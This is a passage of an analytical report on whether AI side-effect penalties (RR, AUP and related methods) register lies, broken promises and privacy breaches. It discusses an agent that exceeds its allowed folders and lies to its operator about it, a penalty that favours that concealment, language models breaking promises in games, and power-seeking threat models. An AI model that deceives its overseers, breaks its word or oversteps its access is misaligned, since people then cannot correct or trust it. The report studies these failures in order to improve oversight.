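A designer who knows how serious each wrong is can choose auxiliary rewards that keep AUP scores in proportion for wrongs the agent commits by acting. With γ = 0.9 again, one reward function might give 9 per step while the vase is intact, and another 1 per step while the marker is clear. After a no-op, they are worth 90 and 10. Breaking the vase loses 81 and scores 0.81, while the breach loses 9 and scores 0.09.

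Turner and colleagues describe how training could supply such functions. A designer might train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use what it learned about attaining those goals as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. The agent would then incur a penalty for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or widgets. The designer could also train the agent to keep promises, but that training would need a reward for keeping them.

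In Turner and colleagues' own experiments, five random functions that gave each state a number between 0 and 1 were enough. They conclude that the values of different goals are correlated. Someone who goes hiking, for example, can't get to the airport as quickly, even though the two goals are unrelated. Without this correlation, they would expect to need an enormous number of random functions before one of them resembled "don't have side effects".

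This explanation works only if the act changes the value of at least some goals. If the agent reads the letter but the model leaves out what the agent learned, no value changes, so the score is 0 with five random functions or five million.

With the marker in the state, random functions do register a breach. Suppose the discount factor is so close to 1 that the time needed to reach a state hardly matters. The value of each function then depends on the best state the agent can still reach. The highest of four random numbers between 0 and 1 is 4/5 on average, and the highest of two is 2/3. A breach reduces the number of reachable states from four to two, so over many functions its score is

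(4/5 − 2/3) / (4/5) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

Breaking the vase also scores 0.17. But opening the canteen menu would score 0.17 too if the marker recorded that. With random functions, the penalty responds to the agent losing options, whatever the reason. This was enough in the gridworlds, where the damage itself changed what the agent could do.

### Scores that don't measure reachability or value

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of AUP's penalty but replace the attainable values with arbitrary scores:

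Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Each qᵢ is an "overseer", any function that gives an act a number, and a₀ is a baseline action. The agent picks the act with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the act. One overseer might be a small language model that rates honesty. If it scores silence, the baseline, at 9 and a false claim to have checked a figure at 2, the lie has a penalty of 7, even if it leaves every state as reachable as before.

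They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games annotated for ethical violations such as deception and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The designer sets a target violation rate, and the method raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise. These are the averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

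| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Baseline action every time | 0% | 35.0 |

At a target of 10%, the penalty roughly halved the violations and slightly reduced reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also detected violations for the method, so the results depend partly on its judgement. The improvement comes from overseers that assess the relevant norms directly, so it is evidence that AUP's formula can combine such judgements, but not that attainable value can replace them.

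The choice of baseline matters just as much. These games have no explicit no-op, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline. Their guarantee about the long-run violation rate assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. If the baseline were the no-op, that assumption would be false at five o'clock, because doing nothing then would mean missing the report. The missed report would again have a penalty of 0, whatever the overseers thought of it.

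If the system then counted the missed report as a violation, it would raise λ, making the agent more likely to do nothing and miss the next promise too. With the step size of 0.1 used in the games and a target of 10%, each missed promise would raise λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. The absolute value can also penalise a true answer. If the honesty overseer gives a true answer a 10 and silence a 9, the true answer has a penalty of 1.

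*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a form of insurance in which an agent pays a toll before each act with outside consequences. A contract specifies which parts of the external state count, and Chen's examples include legal commitments, financial ledgers, databases and communications with third parties. Entering a binding commitment can therefore count as a side effect. The toll is the estimated risk of loss if the agent acts, minus the risk if it takes a safe default fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. If the difference is negative, the agent pays nothing.

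Suppose that missing the report's deadline would cost the firm $100 and that sending the report has an expected loss of $5. If the toll uses expected losses, it is 5 − 100 = −95, so the agent incurs no penalty for sending the report. This is better than RR and AUP, which both penalize sending it. But doing nothing also incurs no penalty, because Chen defines a side effect as a difference from the null action. Reading the private letter also avoids the toll unless it changes some part of the external state that the contract lists.

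A lie sent by email can incur a toll, but the size of the toll depends on the expected loss. Chen proves that the agent can't exceed its risk budget if the system's upper estimates of the tolls are valid. Chen doesn't claim that the tolls improve the agent's behavior overall.

### Measuring effects on other people

RR and AUP count what the agent can still do, but the wrong in each of these cases is done to the colleague. Turner has argued separately that an event has an impact on you if it changes how well you can get what you want, and that impact isn't primarily a change in the state of the world. Preserving a vase matters because of what it means to somebody. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever reach would be a vast physical change, but it wouldn't matter to anyone. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important if you had no idea what anything was made of.

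The theory seems well suited to informational wrongs, since losing someone's trust can damage your prospects with almost no physical change. But the AUP formula measures the agent's own attainable utility, and Turner acknowledges a gap between the concept and any formula so far. The link between them is a conjecture that agents with bad goals cause catastrophes mainly by gaining power over people. If that is right, an agent that gains little power should leave people's prospects largely intact, even if it knows nothing about them. This is a reason to think AUP might prevent catastrophes, but it doesn't apply to a missed report, which harms the colleague without giving the agent any power.

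Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure other people's prospects directly. During the task, the agent receives its own reward multiplied by α₁. On the final step, it also receives a reward for the situation it leaves behind:

final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do from the final state s′. The agent may not know who will come after it or what they will want, so the sum averages over the possible value functions V, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on other people's prospects, respectively.

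In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory with only one key. Both act at the same time, so the caring agent receives a share α₂ of the other's reward at each step instead of a final sum.

| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
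| Above 1 | Waits while the other uses the key first | −33 | −25 |

The caring agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. In another example, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 if anyone walks there. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around, and with a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

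This method can detect a promise broken by doing nothing, because the final reward isn't compared with a no-op. Suppose the colleague's prospects are worth 100 with the report and 90 without it, and sending it reduces the agent's own reward by 1. With both coefficients at 1 and no discount, the agent gets 99 if it sends the report and 90 if it doesn't.

The agent would have the same reason to send the report even if it had never promised to, since the colleague would benefit just as much. A promise makes a difference only if she relies on it. For example, she might have written her own version without the promise. If waiting for the agent leaves her with prospects of 80 instead of 90, the agent loses 19 instead of 9 by missing the deadline.

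Lies are also judged only by their effects on other people. If the polite lie about the colleague's slides improves her prospects, the agent gets a higher reward for telling it. Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent then gains nothing by making her better off than she was at the start, but it still loses nothing by lying. Klassen and colleagues later extended an existing method for physical side effects to people's beliefs, as in their experiment with the wet kitchen floor, but claimed only that it avoids some epistemic side effects in certain cases.

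Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain realistic value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also acknowledge that an agent that expects a negative final reward may have a reason never to finish its task.

### A breach that nobody discovers

Suppose the agent has a copy of the colleague's letter and promises her it will delete the copy by five o'clock, but doesn't. Nobody opens the copy, and she never finds out. Her work, her opportunities and her trust in the agent are the same as if it had kept its promise.

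If the colleague's goals are purely practical, the breach has no impact on her under Turner's theory. The final reward in *Be Considerate* is also the same whether or not the copy still exists. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by how they affect what other agents can do, and the colleague can do everything she could have done without the breach.

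One could reasonably object that she also wants the copy gone, whether or not she ever learns what happened to it. People do care about things they will never discover. If her value function includes this wish and the state records the copy, the breach lowers V(s′) and the agent is penalized. With a loss of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, V(s′) falls by 10.

If the agent reads a letter and closes it, the violation is harder to count, because V depends only on the final state, which may contain no trace of the reading. The version for agents that act at the same time can handle this, since it lets other people's rewards depend on the agent's action. The designer could give the colleague a reward of −20 whenever the agent opens her letter, similar to the garden owner's reward.

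But the designer has to know that she would mind. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning about people's values by observing the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing. Observing the colleague wouldn't reveal her objection, because she can't react to something she doesn't know about, but asking her might. If she says the agent must not open her letters even if she never finds out, the designer can include this in her reward function, but then the penalty comes from the rule she stated.

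### Writing the breach into the outcome

Moral philosophers face a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classic utilitarianism denies that the rightness of an act depends directly on whether the agent promised to do it. The promise can matter indirectly, for instance if breaking it makes people unhappy, but a breach that nobody discovers doesn't have that effect.

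One solution is to include the broken promise in the description of the outcome, which philosophers call consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) argues that this can be done for every plausible theory that doesn't judge acts only by their consequences. You take whatever is relevant under the theory to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. An outcome in which the copy still exists can then rank lower if the agent broke a promise to delete it than if the agent never made one.

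The violation marker adds the same fact to the state, but RR uses it differently. Act-consequentialism compares an act's outcome with the outcomes of all the available alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains. At five o'clock the agent could send the report, and that outcome ranks above one with a broken promise, so doing nothing is wrong. RR with the stepwise baseline doesn't rank outcomes. It compares the agent's action only with the no-op, so doing nothing scores 0 even though it breaks the promise.

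Consequentializing therefore succeeds where the marker fails, but we can't use it to find out which acts are wrong, because its ranking of outcomes is constructed to agree with the original moral theory.

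## Whether a near-zero score is a fault

These repairs all assume that a near-zero score for a lie or a broken promise is a mistake. Some would disagree, because RR and AUP exist to prevent large, irreversible damage and nobody should expect them to penalize a missed report. Others would say that a wrong without consequences hardly matters, so a score near zero is about right. A critic could reply that an agent working among people has to keep its word, and that a penalty that allows it to break promises is unfit for everyday use.

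Whether a near-zero score is a fault depends largely on the agent's job. If the penalty only has to stop the agent from seizing power, a near-zero score for the private letter or the late report is defensible, though the low score for lies is more worrying. If the agent does office work and has no other safeguard, the score is a fault. Neither formula measures harm to other people, so the claim that harmless wrongs deserve low scores doesn't justify either one.

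### A penalty meant to prevent catastrophes

Turner has made the fullest case for judging AUP by how well it prevents catastrophes. He calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would do this to nearly everyone, whatever their goals. His catastrophic convergence conjecture is that unaligned goals "tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A goal is unaligned if the best way of pursuing it involves things we don't want. For example, money, electricity and staying switched on would all help a machine built only to make paperclips. If it took enough of the money and electricity, people could no longer do much.

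Two claims support the conjecture. One is that people's long-term prospects stay reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The other is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if that gives it power to pursue its own goal. Turner allows for exceptions, since doing nothing may be the best way to pursue some unaligned goals, and an agent whose goal was to hurt people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake.

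If the conjecture is true, the penalty only has to stop the agent from gaining power, so a score of 0 for a missed report is what the designer wanted. Turner once gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and gave an ideal form of AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if it is. The chance of both is therefore about 60%. He gave only a 25% chance that there is a simple closed formula for avoiding catastrophe.

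He has also argued that people's goals rarely take the form "this must never happen, even once". A critic had posed a case in which people cared a great deal about never losing to a machine at the board game Go, so that AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe. Turner replied that an agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off. If people can recover from the bad things an agent does, he wrote, the impact measure has worked.

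A promise with a deadline does take this form, since nothing done after five o'clock can get the report to the colleague by five. Turner could answer that the colleague recovers in the sense that matters to him, because her prospects are hardly any worse. That seems right, but it shows only that a late report is not a catastrophe, which nobody disputes. Krakovna and colleagues never claimed that RR was a complete solution, so a lie that it misses does not contradict anything they said.

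The conjecture also doesn't imply that an agent is safe once it stops seeking power. One reader compared this to teleporting people to the moon, where they tend to die because they have no oxygen, but wouldn't necessarily live if they had some.

Lies are a problem for this defence even by its own standards. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner said he expected people to use AUP by giving the agent an imperfect goal, watching what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. He agreed that AUP depends on people being able to correct the agent, which would otherwise pursue its imperfect goal indefinitely.

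But people can correct only what they know about. Suppose an operator asks the agent each evening whether it kept to the folders it was given. It didn't, but she assumes it did. If the state includes her belief, RR penalises the admission and not the lie, as with the unchecked figure, because only the admission would change what she believes. RR therefore slightly favours the answer that stops her from correcting the agent. Turner told Filan that he didn't think AUP helps much against manipulation, except where an agent manipulates people to gain power.

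He had also become less hopeful about using AUP to restrain very powerful systems. Even if researchers could reliably limit an AI's impact, he expected competing firms to keep raising the limit until one of them raised it too far. He was also concerned that AUP doesn't address the risk that training produces an agent with a different goal from the one its designers specified. If he is right, AUP is more promising for the modest use he also described, getting a robot to do a job without breaking things. But a designer who adopts AUP for that purpose can't excuse a low score by saying the penalty is only for catastrophes.

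### Agents meant for ordinary work

Turner invited other researchers to share their doubts in a discussion titled *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, answered that what counts as a bad side effect in the real world seems too complex to capture in a formula. In his view, AUP is meant to avoid this problem by preventing only catastrophic side effects. Even if it succeeds, he argued, people couldn't safely give ordinary goals to an agent whose only safeguard is AUP. They would have to reserve such an agent for reducing the risk of human extinction, where it may be worth accepting lesser harms.

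One of his examples of an ordinary goal was making someone more successful in life. Suppose an office agent has the goal of getting its user promoted. It reads a rival's private letter on the shared drive, which scores 0 if the model leaves out what the agent knows. It promises a colleague a report to win her support and then does nothing, which also scores 0. It falsely tells the manager that it has checked the user's figures, which scores 0.005 if it could correct the manager's belief in one step. The total penalty is 0.005, about a hundredth of the penalty for breaking a vase. Few offices would keep an agent that did these things, even though none of them is a catastrophe.

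Turner disagreed with Wei Dai about how far AUP could go. He gave a 65% chance that some version of it would solve the side-effect problem for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, at least for agents less capable than humans. Follow-up experiments in larger environments provided some evidence for his view. He told Filan that a single auxiliary goal was enough in these experiments, and that the agent sometimes earned more task reward than an agent with no penalty. One reply to Wei Dai cited the experiments, with the caveat that they were very different from the real world.

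The experiments answer part of the objection. They are evidence that an agent can avoid breaking things without a list of what matters, even when there are many things to break. But their environments contained only cells and patterns, so we can't infer from them whether an agent would avoid breaking promises.

In another exchange, a critic asked Turner whether impact measures should also prevent temporary harms. Turner thought that would be a bonus, but not the main purpose. The critic replied that most people understand an impact measure as a way to avoid negative side effects, and that a temporary harm is still a negative side effect. They disagreed partly about what the term "impact measure" means. Someone who buys an agent "with a side-effect penalty" will probably understand that phrase as the critic did.

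Turner had a better reply for small harms. If the vase were easy to replace, the penalty for breaking it would be slight. But the agent doesn't need to break the vase to reach its goal, so even a slight penalty would be a reason to go around it. Low scores are therefore no problem if the penalty favours the better act and that act barely hinders the agent's goal.

The penalty often doesn't favour the better act, so a near-zero score for these wrongs can't be defended by saying that a tiny penalty is enough. The agent can say "I haven't checked it" as quickly as "I've checked it", so a tiny penalty on the lie alone would be enough to tip the choice. But the honest answer can score as much as the lie or more. If the agent has promised to send a report by five o'clock, the penalty at the deadline falls only on keeping the promise, and raising its weight would only make the agent less likely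 to send the report.

The same discussion quotes Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who thought it difficult for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful all at once. Whether an agent may open a letter depends on what people have agreed, so a fully objective measure can't take that into account.

Vika suspected that no impact measure could be both useful and completely independent of values, but she didn't think this mattered much as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching an AI everything people care about. Another participant doubted it would be easier, arguing that if people have to give the AI their own way of describing the world for the measure to work, they might as well teach it their values and drop the measure.

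For promises and private files, Vika's position seems stronger. A list of the agent's promises and the files it may open is far shorter than a complete account of human values. The list also doesn't cover side effects such as broken vases, so the impact measure is still needed.

### Wrongs that harm nobody

Someone who judges acts only by their consequences may think the scores need no correction. J. J. C. Smart discussed the classic case in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). A man stranded on a desert island promises his dying friend that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. After his rescue, he gives the money to a hospital instead, where it does more good. The friend is dead and nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it disappoints no one and doesn't weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart, who defended this kind of utilitarianism, saw no good reason to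 call the gift wrong.

On this view, people condemn harmless breaches out of habit, because most breaches they have seen did some harm. If the agent keeps a copy of a letter it promised to delete, and nobody ever opens the copy or finds out, a score near zero is accurate.

Many philosophers think this leaves something out. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else who was promised nothing. Ross thought it obvious that we should keep the promise, though he accepted that a much larger benefit could justify breaking one. With all its coefficients at 1 and no discount, the final reward in *Be Considerate* is instead 1 higher if the agent breaks the promise.

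David Owens goes further in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), arguing that some acts are "bare wrongings", which wrong a person without damaging any other interest of hers. Suppose the colleague no longer needs the report but hasn't released the agent from its promise. She loses nothing practical if the report never comes. On Owens's account the agent still wrongs her, because the promise gives her authority over whether it has to send the report, and people have an interest in such authority for its own sake.

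Arthur Ripstein gives a similar example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, a stranger enters your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger still wrongs you, because you are entitled to decide how others use your property. An undiscounted RR penalty that compared states after the stranger had left would be exactly 0, as it is for the agent that opens the letter and closes it again.

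Philosophers are more divided about the undetected voyeur, who watches someone at home and never tells anyone. Stanley Benn argued in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971) that secret watching wrongs people by deceiving them about their own situation. Someone who believes she is alone decides what to do based on that belief, which the watcher has made false. Tony Doyle disagreed in *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism* (2009), arguing that watching isn't wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicizes it.

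These cases therefore don't prove that harmless wrongs exist, but someone who agrees with Ross, Owens or Ripstein about even one of them can't accept a low score just because nothing bad followed.

### How consequentialists can reply

Smart accepted the conclusion and would give the money to the hospital. Other consequentialists have tried to explain why breaking the promise is wrong even though this one breach does no harm.

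One explanation comes from rule-consequentialists such as Brad Hooker, who in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) judges an act by the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. If the accepted rule let people break a promise whenever the only witness had died, the dying would know this and could take no comfort in a deathbed promise. A rule without that exception does more good, and the man on the island breaks it. On this view, an impact penalty is wrong to score the single act, because the act is wrong under the rule even if it changes nothing.

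Another explanation is that people are bad at telling which breaches are harmless. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that we should follow fairly simple rules in everyday life, because we lack the time and information to work out every case and are biased in our own favour. His argument applies well to an agent that falsely claims to have checked a figure, since the more it overestimates its own reliability, the lower its penalty and the more freely it would lie.

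A consequentialist can also argue that every breach has some consequences. If there is a 1% chance that the colleague finds out about her letter, and finding out would lower her wellbeing by 50 units, then reading it has an expected loss of 0.5 units. This reply is persuasive for likely or foreseeable effects, but not for remote ones. As Vika points out in the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* discussion, even taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born. Keeping a promise also has unpredictable effects like these, so they give the agent no reason to keep the promise or break it.

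Even if Smart is right about the island, RR and AUP are poor measures for a consequentialist. Suppose an agent promises to remind a patient to take her insulin, then does nothing at the agreed time, and she ends up in hospital. The stepwise penalty for doing nothing is 0, while an agent that remembers the canteen's opening hours may score 0.5. A consequentialist could defend low scores if they went only to harmless acts, but a harmful breach can score as low as a harmless one.

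### One design, many users

Small breaches may add up, especially when one design serves many people. At the 1.2% failure rate that Tang and colleagues found for GPT-6.1 Sol, an assistant that made a million promises needing a scheduling call would leave 12,000 users without the reminder or message they expected. Each breach would score 0, so the total would also be 0.

When the individual scores are small but not zero, the total can be about right. Turner observes that an agent can't lower its AUP penalty by dividing a large effect into small steps. Let qₖ be the value that the agent could attain under one auxiliary function if it took the first k steps of its plan and then waited until the end. Then

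|q₁ − q₀| + |q₂ − q₁| + … + |qₙ − qₙ₋₁| ≥ |qₙ − q₀|

The left side is the sum of the penalties for the n steps, and the right side is the penalty for making the whole change at once. If each of 1,000 lies reduced people's trust by the same small amount, the total penalty would be at least as large as the penalty for destroying that trust all at once, so a near-zero score for each lie would not be a problem.

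This reasoning requires each step to start where the previous one ended. It fails when many copies of an agent act at the same time and each copy compares its own act with its own inaction.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an assistant each tell one user a small lie on the same day. The public will permanently stop trusting the assistant if 1,000 users find out, and about 2,000 do. The state has two features, whether the public trusts the assistant and whether the vase is intact, so losing trust makes two of the four states unreachable. Measured against a day on which every copy stays silent, undiscounted RR is 2/4 = 0.5, as high as for breaking the vase.

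Now we compare the same two futures at the end of the day for a single copy. If this copy had done nothing, the other 9,999 would still have lied, about 2,000 users would still have found out, and trust would still have gone. The number who find out has a standard deviation of 40, so the threshold of 1,000 is 25 standard deviations below the expected number. This copy has practically no chance of making the difference, so it scores 0. The same is true of every other copy, so the scores add up to 0.

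The result is very different near the threshold. If only a tenth of the users found out, the expected number would be 1,000, and each lie would have about a 0.13% chance of being the one that destroyed the public's trust. Each lie would score about 0.0007, and the 10,000 scores would add up to about 6.6, far more than the 0.5 at stake. A penalty that examines one copy at a time can therefore be much too low or much too high.

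Derek Parfit described the moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together the presses leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

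A designer can apply the same idea by scoring the whole design, comparing what happens when all the copies act with what would have happened if none had acted since deployment. This gives the lying assistant a score of 0.5. It would also work for broken promises, because idle copies would have made no promises and lost no one's trust. An honest assistant would score 0 if its answers left trust intact. But the state would have to include public trust, and the designer would need a good forecast of how the public responds to breaches.

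The evidence for such a forecast is thin. Tang and colleagues counted broken promises but didn't measure how users' trust changed afterwards. Song and colleagues studied snooping by people, not by AI systems. Australia's reforms after the Medicare incident suggest a loss of confidence, but they followed one conspicuous breach, not thousands of small ones. A designer can't use this evidence to estimate how many small lies it would take for people to stop relying on an assistant, or how quickly their trust would return.

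Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a broader worry that Turner quotes in the version of *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* on his own site. Christiano expects that AI could make the world change faster and faster, until people depend on systems they no longer understand and lose the ability to choose where they are going. He thinks this is more likely to happen gradually than "with a bang", and he doubts that these terrible outcomes involve any more impact, objectively measured, than the help people wanted from the AI.

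Turner answered that limiting each agent's impact could at least slow such a process. He thought a good measure would ensure that many agents together have no more impact than the sum of their separate budgets. This is reassuring only if that sum is small and the budgets cover what matters, but missed reminders use none of the budget.

### Choosing a penalty

A designer who wants AUP to limit an agent's power can tolerate a score of 0 for a late report, but should worry about lies to the agent's supervisors, who can't correct what it hides from them. Raising λ won't help if the honest answer has the higher penalty, so the designer needs a way to verify the agent's reports, such as logs that the agent can't edit.

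For an agent that handles mail, files and appointments, neither RR nor AUP is enough by itself. Either may still stop the agent from deleting the only copy of someone's data, but rules about promises, access and honesty have to come from elsewhere. Buyers should also ask what the seller means by "side effects", because an agent that passes every test involving crates and vases may still read private letters.

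A designer who thinks that only consequences matter has good reason to choose a measure of other people's prospects, such as the one in *Be Considerate*, over RR or AUP. The undeleted letter would still score near zero, which Smart would accept and Ross would not. If the agent will serve thousands of people, the designer should also set a limit on breaches across all its copies, since each copy may score 0 even when together they have lost the public's trust.

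## Testing for these wrongs and adding a norm check

A buyer can test whether a side-effect penalty covers a wrong by scoring the same act twice, once where it breaks a norm and once where it doesn't. If the scores are equal, the penalty doesn't register the wrong, and the agent needs a separate norm check.

### A matched-pair test

The following procedure is this report's own proposal, not an established test. It requires access to the penalty's world model, so developers and auditors can run it more easily than customers.

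1. Write two situations that differ only in the fact that makes the act wrong. For a private file, this is whether the owner consented, and for a report, whether the agent owes it. For a message, keep the words the same and vary whether they are true.
2. Include that fact in the state if the model allows it. Keep the baseline, discount, rollout and auxiliary functions the same in both situations.
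3. Score the act in both situations and compare the results.
4. Score the proper alternative too, such as sending the report, because the agent's choice depends on which act has the lower penalty.
5. Score some plain physical damage, such as breaking the vase, to check that the setup registers anything at all.

For the private letter, let the state have three features: whether the owner has consented, whether the agent has read the letter, and whether the vase is intact. This gives eight states. The agent can't change the owner's decision, forget the letter or mend the vase.

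If the owner has consented, the agent can reach four states after a no-op, all of them with consent. Reading the letter makes the two unread states unreachable, so undiscounted RR is 2/8 = 0.25. If she hasn't consented, the agent can reach the other four states, and reading the letter makes two of those unreachable, so RR is the same even though the state now records whether the agent had permission. Breaking the vase also scores 0.25, so the setup does register lasting damage.

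AUP needs more careful testing, because random auxiliary functions can make its penalties for reading with and without consent differ by chance. Suppose the discount factor is so close to 1 that only the best reachable state matters. One random function might value the best unread state at 0.9 and the best read state at 0.4 if the owner consented, but at 0.6 and 0.8 if she didn't. Reading with consent then lowers the attainable value by 0.5, while reading without consent leaves it at 0.8. With this function, AUP penalizes only the permitted reading, though another function might reverse that. Over many random functions, both readings score about 0.17, because each cuts the number of reachable states from four to two, as setting the violation marker did. A tester should therefore average over many sets of functions before concluding that AUP has detected the violation.

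Here are the RR scores for all three pairs, with the stepwise baseline.

| Act | When it is wrong | When it is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the letter, without or with consent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doing nothing at five o'clock, with the report owed or not owed | 0 | 0 |
| Saying "I've checked it", falsely or truly | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the third pair, γᵣ is 0.99 and the colleague starts out believing that the agent hasn't checked the figure, so either message changes her belief.

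Unequal scores don't prove that the penalty itself detects the wrong. If the designer has added a violation marker, for example, reading without consent will score higher because of the rule that sets the marker. The tester can delete the marker and rerun the pair to see what the penalty contributes.

Equal scores don't prove that the agent will misbehave, since its training or task reward may favour the proper act. If the agent is finished, a tester should also put it in both situations and compare what it does.

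### Wrongs, power and harm as separate scores

To test conduct, we need labels for wrongs that don't depend on how much damage the wrongs do. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games published by Pan and colleagues in 2023, has such labels. Overman and Bayati tried out their overseers on these games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list.

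The benchmark gives each playthrough three scores besides its game points:

- Ethical violations are wrongs of 13 labelled types. Deception includes white lies and lying by omission, spying includes eavesdropping, and trespassing means entering a place without permission. Another label covers broken promises, contracts and commitments.
- Power adds up the player's influence in four forms: physical energy, money, effects on other people's well-being, and social influence.
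- Disutility counts the scenarios in which the player's actions make other characters worse off.

The polite lie about the colleague's slides would therefore count as a violation even if it gained the player no power and hurt nobody.

Mujtaba and colleagues report correlations between individual labels, but not among the three overall scores. They steered agents toward or away from one label at a time and looked at how the others changed. Power-seeking rose and fell with killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing. But power-seeking, killing and both kinds of harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying. They suggest this is probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him.

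These correlations suggest that a penalty for power or damage may not reduce lying as well, and could make it more attractive where a lie is the gentle way to get something. The evidence is indirect, because the correlations depend on the choices the game writers provided, and the study didn't test RR or AUP.

The study's main purpose was to reduce violations without retraining the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues first trained a separate agent on each of ten games to earn as many points as possible. They also trained a classifier for each label, using other games, to predict whether an action would be a violation. During play, they combined the two:

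π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_label(a)

P_agent(a) is the probability that the trained agent would choose action a, and P_label(a) is a probability that is higher for actions the classifier classifies as free of the violation. With α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and with α = 1 its choice depends only on the classifier.

In the table, points are a percentage of those available. Violation scores are relative to a player that chooses at random, whose score is set at 100. In the steered rows, each violation score comes from an agent steered against that violation.

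| Agent | Points | Deception | Spying | Trespassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 142 | 130 | 197 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful acts | 27.7 | 98 | 111 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 79 | 91 | 93 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 65 | 78 | 83 |

Steering with α = 0.5 cut deception by 44% but reduced the agent's score by almost half. At α = 1, the agent scored no higher than random play. Pan and colleagues' method, which trains the agent with a penalty, reduced deception less but preserved nearly all of the score. Spying and trespassing also fell with steering, but neither drop was statistically significant, because there were only ten games and results varied widely between them. Mujtaba and colleagues left the promise label out of their experiments, so the study doesn't show whether steering would help an agent keep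 its promises.

Shi and colleagues partly fill this gap with their promise-breaking experiments, in which they scored each breach separately from its effects on the group. In one game, going to a bar pays $10 if fewer than half of the players go, and staying home pays nothing. Suppose a model has announced that it will stay home, and only one of the other four players plans to go. If the model goes anyway, it breaks its word and gains $10, but nobody loses anything because only two of the five players are at the bar.

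The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a breach without harming the group, and 38.4% of those to benefit at the group's expense. A test only for harm to the group would have missed the kind of breach that the models committed most readily. However, the prompts told the models to maximize their own payout, which probably made breaches more common than they would be in ordinary work.

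Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to analyze the models' reasoning in 20,428 breaches. For most of the models, the reasoning in the majority of breaches showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. A norm check that searches an agent's reasoning for an intention to deceive would therefore miss many broken promises. Comparing the act with a record of what the agent promised would work better.

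### Benchmarks for language-model agents

The published test most similar to the matched-pair test is a privacy benchmark, *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). It contains 1,026 pairs of cases, each pair built from a single image. Sharing the image is appropriate under contextual integrity in the first case but not in the second. For example, an event photographer might send a picture of someone in traditional dress to a cultural archivist in the first case and to an employer screening job applicants in the second.

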